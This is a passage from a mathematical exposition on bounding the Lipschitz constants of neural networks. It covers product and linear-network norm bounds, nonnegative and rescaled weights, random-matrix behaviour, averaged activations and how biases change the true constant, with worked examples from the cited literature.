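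Proposition 5.10 of Combettes and Pesquet proves the upper bound in this equation for a wider class of networks. The activation functions may have any slopes between −1 and 1, as long as each acts on one entry at a time. The result also covers other norms. For example, when the length of a vector is its largest absolute entry, the bound is the largest row sum of W_L ⋯ W₁. Sending a vector of ones through the linear network and taking the largest output entry gives this number without multiplying any matrices together.

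Whether a network attains the formula depends on the activation function. A tanh network doesn't attain it at large inputs, because the slopes go to zero. Without biases, it still attains the formula at x = 0, but biases can prevent this. For example, tanh(x) + tanh(x + 10) has a linear-network norm of 2, but its slope never gets noticeably above 1 because the two terms are steep in different places.

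The formula may not even give an upper bound when the activation function mixes the entries of its input. Combettes and Pesquet give an example in which W₁ has rows (1, 3) and (3, 3), W₂ has rows (10, 2) and (7, 4), and the activation layer applies an orthogonal matrix with a negative entry before and after tanh. The linear-network norm is 54.72, but the network stretches one small step by a factor of 58.18. The orthogonal matrix reintroduces negative weights, so smaller slopes no longer guarantee smaller entries in the Jacobian.

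*Robust Deep Learning Methods Inspired by Signal Processing Algorithms* (Neacșu, 2023) gives a version for convolutional layers that avoids the huge layer matrix. If every kernel is nonnegative and has stride 1, summing each kernel over its positions produces a small matrix for each layer, with one entry per pair of input and output channels. The norm of the product of these matrices is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The bound is exact for an unbounded image, and with circular padding it is exact at any image size, because a constant image then passes through without edge effects.

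### Networks with negative weights

Some networks with negative weights can be reduced to the nonnegative case. Flipping a neuron means reversing the signs of all its incoming and outgoing weights. Suppose that flipping certain neurons, inputs and outputs would make every weight nonnegative. Then W_l = S_l A_l S_(l−1), where A_l holds the absolute values of the weights and each S is a diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s. Diagonal matrices commute, so S_l D_l S_l = D_l, and

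W_L D_(L−1) ⋯ D₁ W₁ = S_L (A_L D_(L−1) ⋯ D₁ A₁) S₀.

The outer matrices S_L and S₀ do not change any length, so the linear-network norm is an upper bound for such a network too. This is Example 5.9 of Combettes and Pesquet, who also require all inputs to have the same sign. That requirement isn't necessary for Euclidean distance, since reversing an input's sign changes no length.

With ReLU, the result is only an upper bound, because ReLU(−t) is not −ReLU(t) and flipping the signs of a neuron's weights changes the function. In the two-neuron network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), flipping the second neuron turns all four weights into 1. The bound is 2, but the original network's true Lipschitz constant is 1. With tanh, the flipped network computes the same function if the biases are flipped too, and it attains the bound if there are no biases.

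One can test whether a network can be flipped into nonnegative form by fixing the sign of one neuron, following the nonzero weights to work out the signs of the others, and checking for a contradiction. Few networks pass by chance. A 10-by-10 matrix without zeros has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sign patterns, and only 2¹⁹ of them pass.

Proposition 5.12 of Combettes and Pesquet needs no condition on the signs. It replaces every weight by its absolute value and gives the upper bound

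Lip(f) ≤ ‖ |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ‖,

where |W| is the matrix of absolute values. By the triangle inequality, no entry of the Jacobian can exceed the corresponding entry of this product in absolute value. Like the linear-network norm, this bound doesn't change under diagonal rescaling.

The absolute-value bound can be better or worse than the product bound. For the two-by-two network with W₁ = diag(2, 1) and W₂ = diag(1, 3), it gives the true constant of 3, while the product bound is 6. But if both matrices have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), each norm is √2 and the product bound is 2. Taking absolute values raises each norm to 2, and the absolute-value bound is 4. The loss is much larger in wide layers with mixed signs. A 100-by-100 matrix of random 1s and −1s has a norm of about 20, but its matrix of absolute values has norm 100, so in a network of such layers the absolute-value bound is worse by a factor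 of about five per layer. Both bounds are valid, so one can use the smaller.

### Positive weights and the product bound

Nonnegative weights settle the slope condition for ReLU, but not alignment. Consider one input, two hidden neurons and one output, with input weights (1, 0.1) and output weights (0.1, 1). The network computes

0.1·ReLU(x) + ReLU(0.1x) = 0.2·ReLU(x),

so its true constant is 0.2. Each weight matrix has norm √1.01, so the product bound is 1.01 and the tightness ratio is 0.198. The first layer mainly feeds the first hidden neuron, but the output mainly depends on the second. With ε in place of 0.1, the ratio is 2ε/(1 + ε²), which can be as close to zero as one likes.

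The gap is limited by how unequal the weights are. Suppose that in each matrix the largest entry is at most r times the smallest, and all entries are positive. Multiplying any positive vector by such a matrix, or by its transpose, gives a vector whose entries are also within a factor r of each other. Where two layers meet, this holds both for the vector u that arrives and for the top input direction v of the next matrix. The ratios uᵢ/vᵢ then lie between two numbers m and M with M ≤ r²m. Adding up the inequalities (uᵢ − mvᵢ)(Mvᵢ − uᵢ) ≥ 0 over all i gives

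(m + M)(u·v) ≥ ‖u‖² + mM‖v‖² ≥ 2√(mM) · ‖u‖ · ‖v‖.

The cosine of the angle between u and v is therefore at least 2√(mM)/(m + M), which is at least 2r/(1 + r²). The network loses at most this factor each time one layer meets the next, so a ReLU network with L such matrices has a tightness ratio of at least

( 2r/(1 + r²) )^(L−1).

For r = 2 the factor is 0.8. For r = 10 it is 20/101 = 0.198, which equals the ratio in the example above. So for two matrices, no limit that depends only on r can be better.

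The bound can be exact even when the entries of a matrix are unequal. Suppose every row and column of a nonnegative square matrix W sums to 1. Then W and Wᵀ both map the vector of ones to itself, so this vector is a strictly positive eigenvector of WᵀW with eigenvalue 1. By the second part of the theorem, 1 is the largest eigenvalue, so ‖W‖ = 1. If all matrices in a network are of this kind, they share the same Perron vector and are aligned at any depth. The product bound is then 1, and a ReLU network attains it for any biases, because once the inputs are large enough for every ReLU to be active, increasing them all by the same amount increases every output by that amount.

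The entries within such a matrix can be very unequal. The identity matrix qualifies, and so does a matrix that averages all its inputs. A rectangular matrix qualifies if all its rows have the same sum a and all its columns have the same sum b, and its norm is then √(ab). Blur filters on a single-channel image with circular padding meet this condition, so a stack of them also attains the product bound.

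### Rescaling that closes the gap

If all weights are strictly positive, one can always rescale the hidden neurons so that the layers share their top directions. The factors follow from the top singular vectors of the multiplied-out matrix P = W_L ⋯ W₁. Let σ be its norm, x its top input direction and y its top output direction, so that Px = σy and Pᵀy = σx. Both vectors are strictly positive. The construction sends x forward and y backward through the network:

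1. Set p₀ = x and compute p_l = W_l p_(l−1) for each layer in turn.
2. Set q_L = y and compute q_(l−1) = W_lᵀ q_l, going back to the input.
3. For each hidden layer, let D_l be the diagonal matrix whose entries are the square roots of those of p_l divided by those of q_l.

(D_l now stands for rescaling factors, not for slopes.) The rescaled weight matrices are M_l = D_l⁻¹ W_l D_(l−1). To find their norms, let z_l be the vector whose entries are the square roots of the products of the entries of p_l and q_l. It equals both D_l⁻¹p_l and D_l q_l. Therefore

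M_l z_(l−1) = D_l⁻¹ W_l p_(l−1) = D_l⁻¹ p_l = z_l,

M_lᵀ z_l = D_(l−1) W_lᵀ q_l = D_(l−1) q_(l−1) = z_(l−1).

Together these give M_lᵀ M_l z_(l−1) = z_(l−1), so z_(l−1) is an eigenvector of M_lᵀ M_l with eigenvalue 1. Because z_(l−1) is strictly positive, this eigenvalue must be the largest, so M_l has norm 1. The vector z_l is a top output direction of M_l and a top input direction of M_(l+1), which is the alignment condition.

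Diagonal rescaling must leave the network's inputs and outputs unchanged, so D₀ and D_L must both equal the identity I. Because p_L = σy and q₀ = σx, the formula instead gives D₀ = I/√σ and D_L = √σ·I. Replacing both with I multiplies the norms of the first and last matrices by √σ each, so the product of all the norms becomes σ, the linear-network norm. No rescaling can bring the product bound below σ, so these factors are the best possible.

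In the example with weights (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), P is the number 0.2, and x = y = 1. The forward vector p₁ is (1, 0.1) and the backward vector q₁ is (0.1, 1), so the squared factors are 10 and 0.1. Dividing the input weights by √10 ≈ 3.162 and √0.1 ≈ 0.316, and multiplying the output weights by the same factors, makes all four weights about 0.316. Each matrix then has norm √0.2 ≈ 0.447, and the product of the norms is 0.2, the true constant.

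The matrices from Combettes and Pesquet's counterexample are a larger test, this time with an ordinary ReLU layer between them. Their norms are 5.16 and 12.84, so the product bound is 66.29. Rescaling with factors of 0.51 and 0.98 makes both norms 7.40 and lowers their product to 54.72, which equals the norm of the linear network.

The calculation is mostly power iteration. One sends a positive vector forward through all the matrices and back through their transposes, rescales it to length one, and repeats. After convergence, one more forward and backward pass gives all the p's and q's.

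If some weights are zero, the best factors may exist only as a limit. For example, with input weights (1, 1) and output weights (1, 0), the second hidden neuron has no effect on the output. Multiplying its incoming weight by c > 0 gives a product bound of √(1 + c²), which approaches the linear-network norm of 1 as c goes to zero but never reaches it. In general, we can get a product bound arbitrarily close to the linear-network norm by adding a small enough positive number to every weight, computing the factors, and applying them to the original matrices.

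For activation functions other than ReLU, rescaling the weights generally changes the network's function, but the bound computed from the rescaled weights still holds for the original network. Kuang and colleagues show this by inserting the factors and their inverses into the original Jacobian. The factors and the slope matrices are all diagonal, so they commute, and the slope matrices are unchanged. This argument requires only that the activation function acts on each entry separately and has slopes of at most 1 in absolute value.

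The construction is also useful when the signs are mixed. One computes the factors from the absolute values |W_l| and applies them to the signed matrices W_l. A matrix's norm is at most the norm of its matrix of absolute values, so the rescaled product bound is at most ‖ |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ‖, the bound of Proposition 5.12. It can be much lower if the signs within the layers cancel. For two layers whose matrices both have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the factors are all equal and the product bound stays at 2, half of the absolute-value bound. These factors are not always the best ones for a signed network, but computing them requires no search.

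Numerical analysts studied diagonal scaling long before it came up for neural networks, for example in Stoer and Witzgall's *Transformations by Diagonal Matrices in a Normed Space* (1962). Control engineers call the version for a single square matrix Perron scaling, after work by Michael Safonov. For example, the matrix A with rows (1, 4) and (1, 1) has largest eigenvalue 3 but norm 4.30. Diagonal scaling can halve the upper right entry and double the lower left one, which gives rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) and lowers the norm to 3. If a deep network repeats the layer A many times, its Lipschitz constant grows by a factor of about 3 per layer, while the unscaled product bound grows by a factor of 4.30.

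Deep networks usually have different matrices in different layers, so no single eigenvalue gives the growth rate. In *The Joint Spectral Radius of Neural Networks*, Deidda, Guglielmi and Tudisco instead use the fastest growth per layer that any sequence of the available layers can produce. They consider layers that preserve order, meaning that larger inputs never give smaller outputs, and whose output at most doubles when the input doubles. They prove that, for two fixed positive inputs, the distance between the outputs grows no faster than about this rate.

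A similar rescaling is even simpler when lengths are sums of absolute values. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) gives every neuron a weight in this sum and shows how to find the weights that minimize the Lipschitz bound for given output weights. This takes one backward pass, because the best weights for a layer are |W_l|ᵀ times those of the next layer. In the example with the true constant 0.2, the unweighted norms are 1.1 and 1, so their product is 1.1. Starting from an output weight of 1, the backward pass gives (0.1, 1) for the hidden neurons and 0.2 for the input, which is again the true constant.

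### Random signs

The layers of a network with random signs are much further from alignment. Take L large square matrices whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, scaled so that each matrix has norm 2. Penson and Życzkowski (2011), in *Product of Ginibre matrices*, derive how the singular values of their product are distributed. The squared singular values fill the interval from 0 to (L + 1)^(L+1)/L^L. As *Generating random density matrices* (2010) notes, the upper end of this interval also gives the size of the largest one. Dividing its square root by the product of the norms gives

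‖W_L ⋯ W₁‖ / ( ‖W_L‖ ⋯ ‖W₁‖ ) → √( (L + 1)^(L+1) / L^L ) / 2^L.

Penson and Życzkowski work with complex matrices, but *On the Asymptotic Distribution of Singular Values of Products* (Alexeev and Götze, 2010) finds the same limiting distribution more generally, for square matrices with independent entries.

The ratio falls quickly because the norm of the product grows slowly. For large L, the upper end of the interval is close to e·(L + ½), so the norm grows only like the square root of the depth. *Products of Independent Gaussian Random Matrices* (2015) shows that the L-th root of the norm tends to 1, whereas each single matrix has norm 2.

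Removing the signs brings the ratio close to 1 in wide layers. Suppose the entries of an n-by-n matrix W have mean μ > 0 and standard deviation s. Each entry of W times the vector of ones is then about nμ, with random deviations of about s√n. In a wide layer these deviations are small relative to nμ, so the vector of ones is nearly a top direction of every matrix, and the top vectors of neighbouring layers almost coincide. To leading order, the ratio for L matrices is (1 + s²/(μ²n))^(−(L−1)). The last column of the table gives this value for Gaussian matrices of width 100 with every entry replaced by its absolute value.

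| Matrices | Norm of the product, mean zero | Product of the norms | Ratio, mean zero | Ratio, absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.60 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 3.08 | 8 | 0.385 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 3.86 | 32 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 5.34 | 1024 | 0.005 | 0.95 |

The mean-zero ratios are limits for very wide layers, but they seem to be a fair guide to small layers too. The average ratio was 0.37 in Combettes and Pesquet's small random networks with three matrices. For a ReLU network, this ratio equals the tightness ratio when the weights are replaced by their absolute values, but not when their signs are random. The product bound of a ten-layer positive network with random weights is therefore only about 5% too high, even without rescaling.

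### What nonnegative weights cost

In a network with nonnegative weights and increasing activation functions, raising an input never lowers an output, so the network can't compute x₁ − x₂, for instance. With ReLU, every output is also a convex function of the inputs, so it can't rise and then level off as min(x, 1) does.

In some applications, we want an increasing function. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, trains malware detectors on features that are either present or absent. With nonnegative weights, an attacker who can only add features to a malicious program cannot lower its score. Kouzemtchenko starts from such a network, then relaxes the constraint to improve accuracy. Piotrowski, Cavalcante and Gabor (2024) point out in *Fixed points of nonnegative neural networks* that the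 constraint can be physical in analog hardware, because the weights are the conductances of resistors. They also cite earlier experiments in which nonnegative weights made a network easier to interpret without much loss of accuracy.

On images the loss can be large. Neacșu compared ordinary signed networks with fully nonnegative ones and with a hybrid called ABBA, which allows negative weights only in the first and last layers. The figures are test accuracies in percent:

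| Data | Layers | Signed | Nonnegative | ABBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | dense | 98.35 | 94.95 | 98.33 |
| MNIST | convolutional | 98.68 | 93.27 | 98.70 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | dense | 90.00 | 84.56 | 90.02 |
| Fashion MNIST | convolutional | 90.20 | 83.09 | 90.17 |
| Rock-paper-scissors hands | convolutional | 98.86 | 67.30 | 99.08 |
| CelebA (faces, two classes) | convolutional | 90.17 | 61.04 | 90.21 |

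The nonnegative networks lose 3 to 7 points on the two easier datasets and about 30 on the others. In these networks, brightening a pixel can't lower the score of any class, so one class can gain on another only if its score rises more. This makes it hard for the network to use a dark area as evidence.

The constraint seems to do less harm when the inputs are already extracted features. Neacșu also trained nonnegative networks to recognise hand gestures from electrical signals of the forearm muscles, with eight summary values per sensor as inputs. During training, a projection step kept the weights nonnegative and the norm of the product of the weight matrices below a chosen limit. *Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off For Positively Weighted Neural Networks* (Neacșu, Pesquet and Burileanu, 2020) had already combined these two kinds of constraint. For seven gestures, the best method reached 85%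 accuracy with a Lipschitz constant of 0.65, and 95% with a constant of 0.95. A conventionally trained network reached 99.78%. Part of that difference is probably due to the small Lipschitz constant rather than the nonnegative weights.

One remedy is to change the activation function. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that nonnegative networks can approximate any increasing function if their activations level off on alternating sides. ReLU levels off on the left, and −ReLU(−t) on the right. They also show that switching sides is equivalent to switching the sign of the weights. For example, min(x, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) uses two weights of −1, and replacing ReLU(t) with −ReLU(−t) makes both positive. By Example 5.9, the linear-network norm remains an upper bound for such networks, but they can still represent only increasing functions.

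Allowing negative weights in the first and last layers removes this limit too. If the first layer passes on both x and −x, no two different inputs are comparable, because whenever one entry of the pair rises, another falls. Requiring the rest of the network to be increasing then excludes no functions. A signed last layer can subtract one convex function from another, which removes the restriction to convex functions. *Stable Learning Using Spiking Neural Networks Equipped with Affine Encoders and Decoders* uses the same arrangement for networks of spiking neurons, with all-positive connections inside the network and unrestricted first and last maps. These networks can approximate smooth functions at the best possible rate.

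ABBA networks are named after the form of their inner matrices, which have nonnegative blocks A and B in the first row and B and A in the second. Such a matrix maps the pair (h, −h) to ((A − B)h, −(A − B)h), so it can apply any signed matrix W if A holds the positive entries of W and B holds the absolute values of its negative entries. With an odd activation function such as tanh, the hidden layers keep this paired form, and Neacșu shows that other signed networks also have an ABBA form.

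The Lipschitz bound depends on the sum A + B, not the difference. Neacșu's bound is the norm of the first matrix, times the norm of the last, times the norm of the product of all the sums A + B. When an existing signed network is converted, A + B is the matrix of absolute values |W|, and the bound becomes ‖ |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ‖. This is the bound of Proposition 5.12, which can be much worse than the product bound when the signs are mixed. Conversion alone therefore doesn't tighten the bound, and the method depends on training A and B with the bound as a constraint. An ABBA network also needs about twice as many weights as a signed network of the same width. Neacșu reports the good results for small models and leaves deep ones to future work.

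For networks with complex weights, Neacșu restricts the phases instead of the signs. All weights of an inner layer share one phase, while each input and each output may have its own. The bound is then the norm of the product of the matrices of weight magnitudes. Neacșu tested this on noisy piano recordings, measuring quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio. With one activation function, a network with a bound of 0.93 reached 29.0 decibels, compared with 30.2 for an unconstrained network with a bound of 120. When an attacker altered the inputs, the constrained network reached 28.7 decibels and the unconstrained one 22.1.

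## Activation functions and biases

The true Lipschitz constant depends on the biases and on the activation function as a whole, whereas the product bound depends only on the activation function's largest slope and not on the biases. In some networks, changing the biases while keeping the weights fixed can move the true constant from zero to the full bound. The largest value that changing the biases can produce depends on the activation function's range of slopes.

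### Where the slopes are steepest

A network attains its bound only if the neurons that matter all have their steepest slopes at the same input, which is much easier with some activation functions than with others.

| Activation function | Slopes | A neuron is steepest when it receives | All neurons are steepest at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 or 1 | any positive number | if some input turns them all on |
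| tanh | above 0, up to 1 | exactly 0 | at x = 0 if there are no biases |
| sigmoid | above 0, up to 1/4 | exactly 0 | at x = 0 with one hidden layer and no biases |
| absolute value | −1 or 1 | any number except 0 | at almost every input |
| sine | −1 to 1 | a multiple of π | at x = 0 if there are no biases |

With biases, the first layer's tanh neurons can all reach their maximum slope at the same input x only if W₁x + b₁ = 0 has a solution, which is rare if the layer has more neurons than inputs. For ReLU neurons, the condition is W₁x + b₁ > 0 in every component, which a whole region of inputs can satisfy.

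The sigmoid equals ½ + ½·tanh(t/2), so its slope never exceeds 1/4. Even without biases, the neurons in a deep sigmoid network usually don't operate where the sigmoid is steepest, at t = 0. At x = 0 every first-layer neuron outputs 1/2, so each second-layer neuron receives half the sum of its incoming weights instead of zero.

The absolute value can also bring two layers closer to alignment than ReLU can, because it can reverse signs where ReLU has to switch neurons off. If the top directions of neighbouring layers are independent and random, a wide layer can preserve up to 2/π of the product bound, twice as much as with ReLU. For five matrices with one dominant singular value each, the product bound is then at least 6 times too large, compared with 97 times for ReLU.

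### Averaged operators

Combettes and Pesquet describe the range of slopes by a single number a between 0 and 1. An activation function R is a-averaged if

R(t) = (1 − a)·t + a·Q(t),

where Q is a function with Lipschitz constant at most 1. The slopes of Q lie between −1 and 1, so those of R lie between 1 − 2a and 1. Conversely, if the slopes of R lie between m and 1, with m at least −1, then a = (1 − m)/2 works.

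The identity has a = 0, and ReLU and tanh have a = 1/2. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of setting them to zero, and a factor of 0.1 gives a = 0.45. The swish function t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) has slopes from about −0.1 to 1.1. Combettes and Pesquet divide it by 1.1 and obtain a ≈ 0.546. The absolute value and the sine have a = 1.

For a network with two weight matrices, the definition leads directly to an upper bound. The outputs for two inputs x and y differ by

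W₂R(W₁x + b) − W₂R(W₁y + b) = (1 − a)·W₂W₁(x − y) + a·W₂[Q(W₁x + b) − Q(W₁y + b)].

The first term on the right has length at most (1 − a)·‖W₂W₁‖·‖x − y‖. In the second, the bracket is no longer than W₁(x − y), because Q does not increase distances. Together these give

Lip(f) ≤ (1 − a)·‖W₂W₁‖ + a·‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖.

The bound is a weighted average of the linear-network norm and the product bound. For ReLU it is the unweighted average, which also follows from splitting the slopes. For the absolute value and the sine, a = 1, so the bound reduces to the product bound.

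Kuang and colleagues use the function f(x) = σ(μx) − σ(λx), with μ > λ > 0, to compare ranges of slopes. If σ is the identity, the constant is μ − λ. If one knows only that the slopes lie between 0 and 1, the best possible bound is μ, and for slopes between −1 and 1 it is μ + λ. The averaged bound gives all three values after diagonal rescaling. With input weights √μ and √λ and output weights √μ and −√λ, the linear-network norm is μ − λ and the product bound is μ + λ, so the averaged bound is

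(1 − a)(μ − λ) + a(μ + λ) = μ − λ + 2aλ.

For more layers, the same split applies at each hidden layer. One part keeps the matrices on either side multiplied together, with weight 1 − a, and the other separates them, with weight a. Three matrices and a = 1/2 give

¼ ( ‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃W₂‖·‖W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖·‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖·‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖ ).

The number of terms doubles with each additional matrix, but Combettes and Pesquet also give a recursion that needs only the norms of products of consecutive matrices. For ten matrices, there are 512 terms but only 55 such norms.

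Their simulation of 1,000 random three-matrix ReLU networks compares this bound with the largest Jacobian norm over all on-off patterns. Each network has 16 hidden neurons and therefore 65,536 patterns. The table gives three quantities as fractions of the product bound.

| Quantity | Average | Smallest of the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| averaged bound | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| maximum over activation patterns | 0.45 | 0.24 |
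| linear-network norm | 0.37 | 0.12 |

In these small networks, the averaged bound closes on average about 60% of the gap between the product bound and the maximum over patterns, and it requires computing only six matrix norms.

Combettes and Pesquet also prove that the averaged bound never falls when a increases. They suggest that functions with a = 1/2 are therefore better for stability than functions with a larger a. This comparison is reasonable if the weights are the same, but less convincing if each network is trained to satisfy a given bound, because a network with a larger a may have a Lipschitz constant closer to its bound. Kuang and colleagues follow this reasoning and use an activation made of cosines and sines.

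### An activation that mixes neurons

The derivation of the averaged bound does not require R to act on each neuron separately. The formula for nonnegative weights does, which is why it fails in Combettes and Pesquet's Example 5.11, the network with positive weights that stretches a small step by a factor of 58.18 although its linear-network norm is 54.72. The orthogonal matrix that its activation layer applies before and after tanh is

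U = ½ · [ √3, 1 ; 1, −√3 ].

One can find the reason for the failure by multiplying U into the weight matrices, W₁ with rows (1, 3) and (3, 3) and W₂ with rows (10, 2) and (7, 4). The network is then an ordinary tanh network with matrices UW₁ and W₂U:

- UW₁ has rows (2.37, 4.10) and (−2.10, −1.10).
- W₂U has rows (9.66, 3.27) and (8.06, 0.04).

The incoming weights of the second neuron are now negative and its outgoing weights positive, so it partly cancels the effect of the first. The Jacobian norm is 54.72 when both slopes are 1 and rises to 59.54 when the second slope is 0. The latter is the length of the first column of W₂U times the length of the first row of UW₁ (12.58 · 4.73). It is the largest value for any slopes between 0 and 1, and Combettes and Pesquet give it as their sharpest bound. Their averaged bound is 60.50, the mean of 54.72 and the product bound, 66.29.

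The value 59.54 is also the network's true Lipschitz constant, because as the input moves far out along the line where the first neuron receives zero, the first slope stays at 1 and the second approaches zero. Combettes and Pesquet measured a stretch of 58.18 at the input (−3.4, 2). The measurement is slightly lower because the first neuron receives 0.15 there and the second 4.9, which makes the slopes about 0.977 and 0.0002.

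Activation functions that sort neurons also make each output depend on several inputs. Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024) note in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* that the product bound still holds for these functions because sorting does not increase distances.

### The worst-bias constant

The biases affect the Jacobian W_L D_(L−1) ⋯ D₁ W₁ only through the slopes in the D's. Scaman and Virmaux remove this dependence by letting each slope take any value between 0 and 1, whether or not an input produces it. The largest Jacobian norm over all these slopes is an upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant. With the other slopes fixed, the norm is a convex function of each slope, so it is largest at 0 or 1, and only those two values need to be checked.

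For a ReLU network, this maximum has an exact meaning. It is the worst-bias constant, the largest true constant the network can have if one keeps the weights and chooses the biases freely:

max over biases of Lip(f) = max over on-off patterns of ‖W_L D_(L−1) ⋯ D₁ W₁‖.

The left side can't exceed the right, because for any biases the true constant is the largest Jacobian norm among the patterns that occur. To prove that the two are equal, take a pattern that gives the maximum on the right. The following biases produce it at the input x = 0:

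1. In the first layer, set the bias of each neuron to 1 if it should be on and to −1 if it should be off.
2. Compute the outputs h₁ of that layer at x = 0.
3. In the second layer, subtract W₂h₁ from the vector of desired 1s and −1s, and use the result as the biases.
4. Continue in the same way through the remaining hidden layers.

Every neuron's pre-activation is now exactly 1 or −1 at x = 0. Small changes to the input don't change these signs, so the activation pattern holds on an open region, and the network's true Lipschitz constant is at least the norm of the Jacobian there.

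The simplest case where this matters is the two-neuron network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), whose true constant is 1. With biases (1, 1), it computes

ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x),

which has slope 2 between −1 and 1 and slope 1 elsewhere. The biases raise the true constant to 2, the product bound. Biases of 0.001 have the same effect, although the steep part is then only 0.002 wide. The Lipschitz constant can thus jump when a bias moves away from zero, and one can't neglect a bias because it is small.

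The linear-network norm is the Jacobian norm of the pattern with all neurons on, so it is always a lower bound on the worst-bias constant. In the early LipSDP results, the semidefinite bound came close to the linear-network norm. The worst-bias constant lies between the two, so those results located it precisely. It also follows that some choice of biases makes a ReLU network attain its product bound if and only if its weights pass the linear-network test.

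The same argument works for other activation functions that act on each neuron separately. When the biases are free, only the smallest and largest slopes of the activation function matter. A bias can make a tanh neuron receive 0, where its slope is 1, or a very large number, where its slope is almost 0. A tanh network therefore has the same worst-bias constant as a ReLU network with the same weights, except that the true constant may only approach it. For the absolute value and the sine, one maximises over slopes of −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1.

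For ReLU, zero biases are the opposite extreme. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, prove that no choice of biases gives a smaller true constant than setting them all to zero. They consider the rescaled function f(rx)/r for a large number r, leaving out the output bias, which doesn't affect the constant. Rescaling the input and output in this way does not change the Lipschitz constant, but it divides all biases by r:

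ReLU(W₁rx + b₁)/r = ReLU(W₁x + b₁/r).

As r grows, the rescaled functions converge to the network without biases, so removing the biases can't increase the Lipschitz constant. The constant of a ReLU network therefore lies between its value with zero biases and its largest value over all choices of biases. The lower bound can fail for tanh. For example, tanh(x) + tanh(x) has constant 2, its slope at zero, but using a bias to shift one term far to the side lowers the constant to about 1.

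In wide random networks, the true Lipschitz constant can be far below both the product bound and the worst-bias constant. For a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of N ReLU neurons and one output, with N much larger than d, Dirksen and colleagues draw the first-layer weights with standard deviation √(2/N) and the output weights with standard deviation 1. The product bound is then about √(2N). We can estimate the worst-bias constant by fixing a direction v and turning on only the neurons that increase the output along v. About half of them do, and their contributions add up to about √(2N)/π, or 0.32 of the bound. Dirksen and colleagues report that the true constant is only of order √d, whatever distribution the biases come from, as long as they are independent of the weights. Otherwise, one could choose the worst biases for the given weights. As the layer gets wider, the worst-bias constant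 remains a fixed fraction of the product bound while the tightness ratio goes to zero.

Their results for deep networks are less complete. Without biases and with very wide layers, the Lipschitz constant is of order √(d·ln(eL)) for L hidden layers, so it hardly grows with depth. With random biases from a fixed symmetric distribution such as a Gaussian, their upper bound is of order √d·(√L + √(ln N)). Biases may therefore make the constant grow with depth, but far more slowly than the product bound, which grows by a factor of about 2.8 per layer for these weights.

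### Biases that switch the constant on and off

Kuang and colleagues construct networks in which changing only the biases moves the true Lipschitz constant between zero and a fixed fraction of the product bound. The ReLU network in their Theorem 2.2 has one input, an even number d of hidden neurons and one output. All input weights are 1, and the output weights alternate between −1 and 1. Both weight matrices have spectral norm √d, so the product bound is d.

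If all biases are 1, the neurons cancel in pairs and the output is always zero. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the network computes

(d/2)·[ ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x + 1) ].

Between −1 and 1 only the second term changes, so the slope is −d/2. With 100 neurons, the bound is 100 for both choices of biases, but the true Lipschitz constant is 0 for one and 50 for the other. The value 50 is also the worst-bias constant, because the slope is steepest when all neurons with one sign are on and the rest are off.

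Independent random biases give a result in between. As x increases, the neurons turn on one after another, and each changes the slope by 1 or −1. The slope therefore follows a random walk that returns to zero after d steps. The slope's largest absolute value is on average a little below √d, which is less than 10 for 100 neurons.

In the construction for tanh, m pairs of neurons compute m·[tanh(x) − tanh(x + t)]. The product bound is 2m for every shift t. The function is zero when t = 0. When t = 1, its slope at x = 0 is 0.58m, and as t grows, the true constant approaches m, half of the bound.

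In Theorem 2.3, Kuang and colleagues use 2d sine neurons whose weights are all 1. Without biases the network computes 2d·sin(x), which attains the bound of 2d. Shifting every second neuron by π makes neighbouring neurons cancel, and the constant is zero. Intermediate shifts give intermediate constants, because

sin(x) + sin(x + b) = 2cos(b/2)·sin(x + b/2).

So a shift of b in every second neuron gives a tightness ratio of |cos(b/2)|, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

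The sine example depends on the input weights being exactly equal. In sin(x) + sin(1.001x + π), the two terms nearly cancel around x = 0, where the slope is only −0.001. But they gradually move out of step, and at x = 1000π ≈ 3142 they reach their maximum slopes of 1 and 1.001 together. The true constant is therefore 2.001, which agrees with the product bound to six decimal places. For a single input and generic weights, the sines eventually come arbitrarily close to any combination of phases, so the biases do not affect the Lipschitz constant over all inputs, although they still determine how steep the function is near the data.

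A bias can also determine whether a neuron is dead, meaning that its slope is zero for every input. In Kuang and colleagues' example with a product bound of one million, y = ReLU(1000x) feeds z = ReLU(−1000y), which is always zero. Changing the second bias from 0 to 1 makes z positive when y is below 0.001. For x between 0 and one millionth, z is then 1 − 1,000,000x, so the true constant rises from zero to one million and equals the product bound.

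Kuang and colleagues also give a version that can occur deep inside a network. If u is the output of an earlier neuron and p < q are two thresholds, the neuron

z = α·ReLU( q − p − ReLU(u − p) )

changes only while u is between p and q, and then with slope −α. If α is a million, the constant of the whole network may depend on whether u ever enters that interval. To find out, one must know which values an inner neuron can take, and computing this exactly is itself NP-hard.

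### Methods that use only the weights

Semidefinite methods such as LipSDP take the range of slopes into account and are often much tighter than the product bound, but they do not use the biases. Pauli and colleagues write out the matrix inequality that LipSDP solves, which contains the weights, the unknown bound and a set of unknown multipliers, but no biases. The biases cancel because the method compares two inputs at a time. If a layer receives x and y, its neurons receive W₁x + b₁ and W₁y + b₁, which differ by W₁(x − y).

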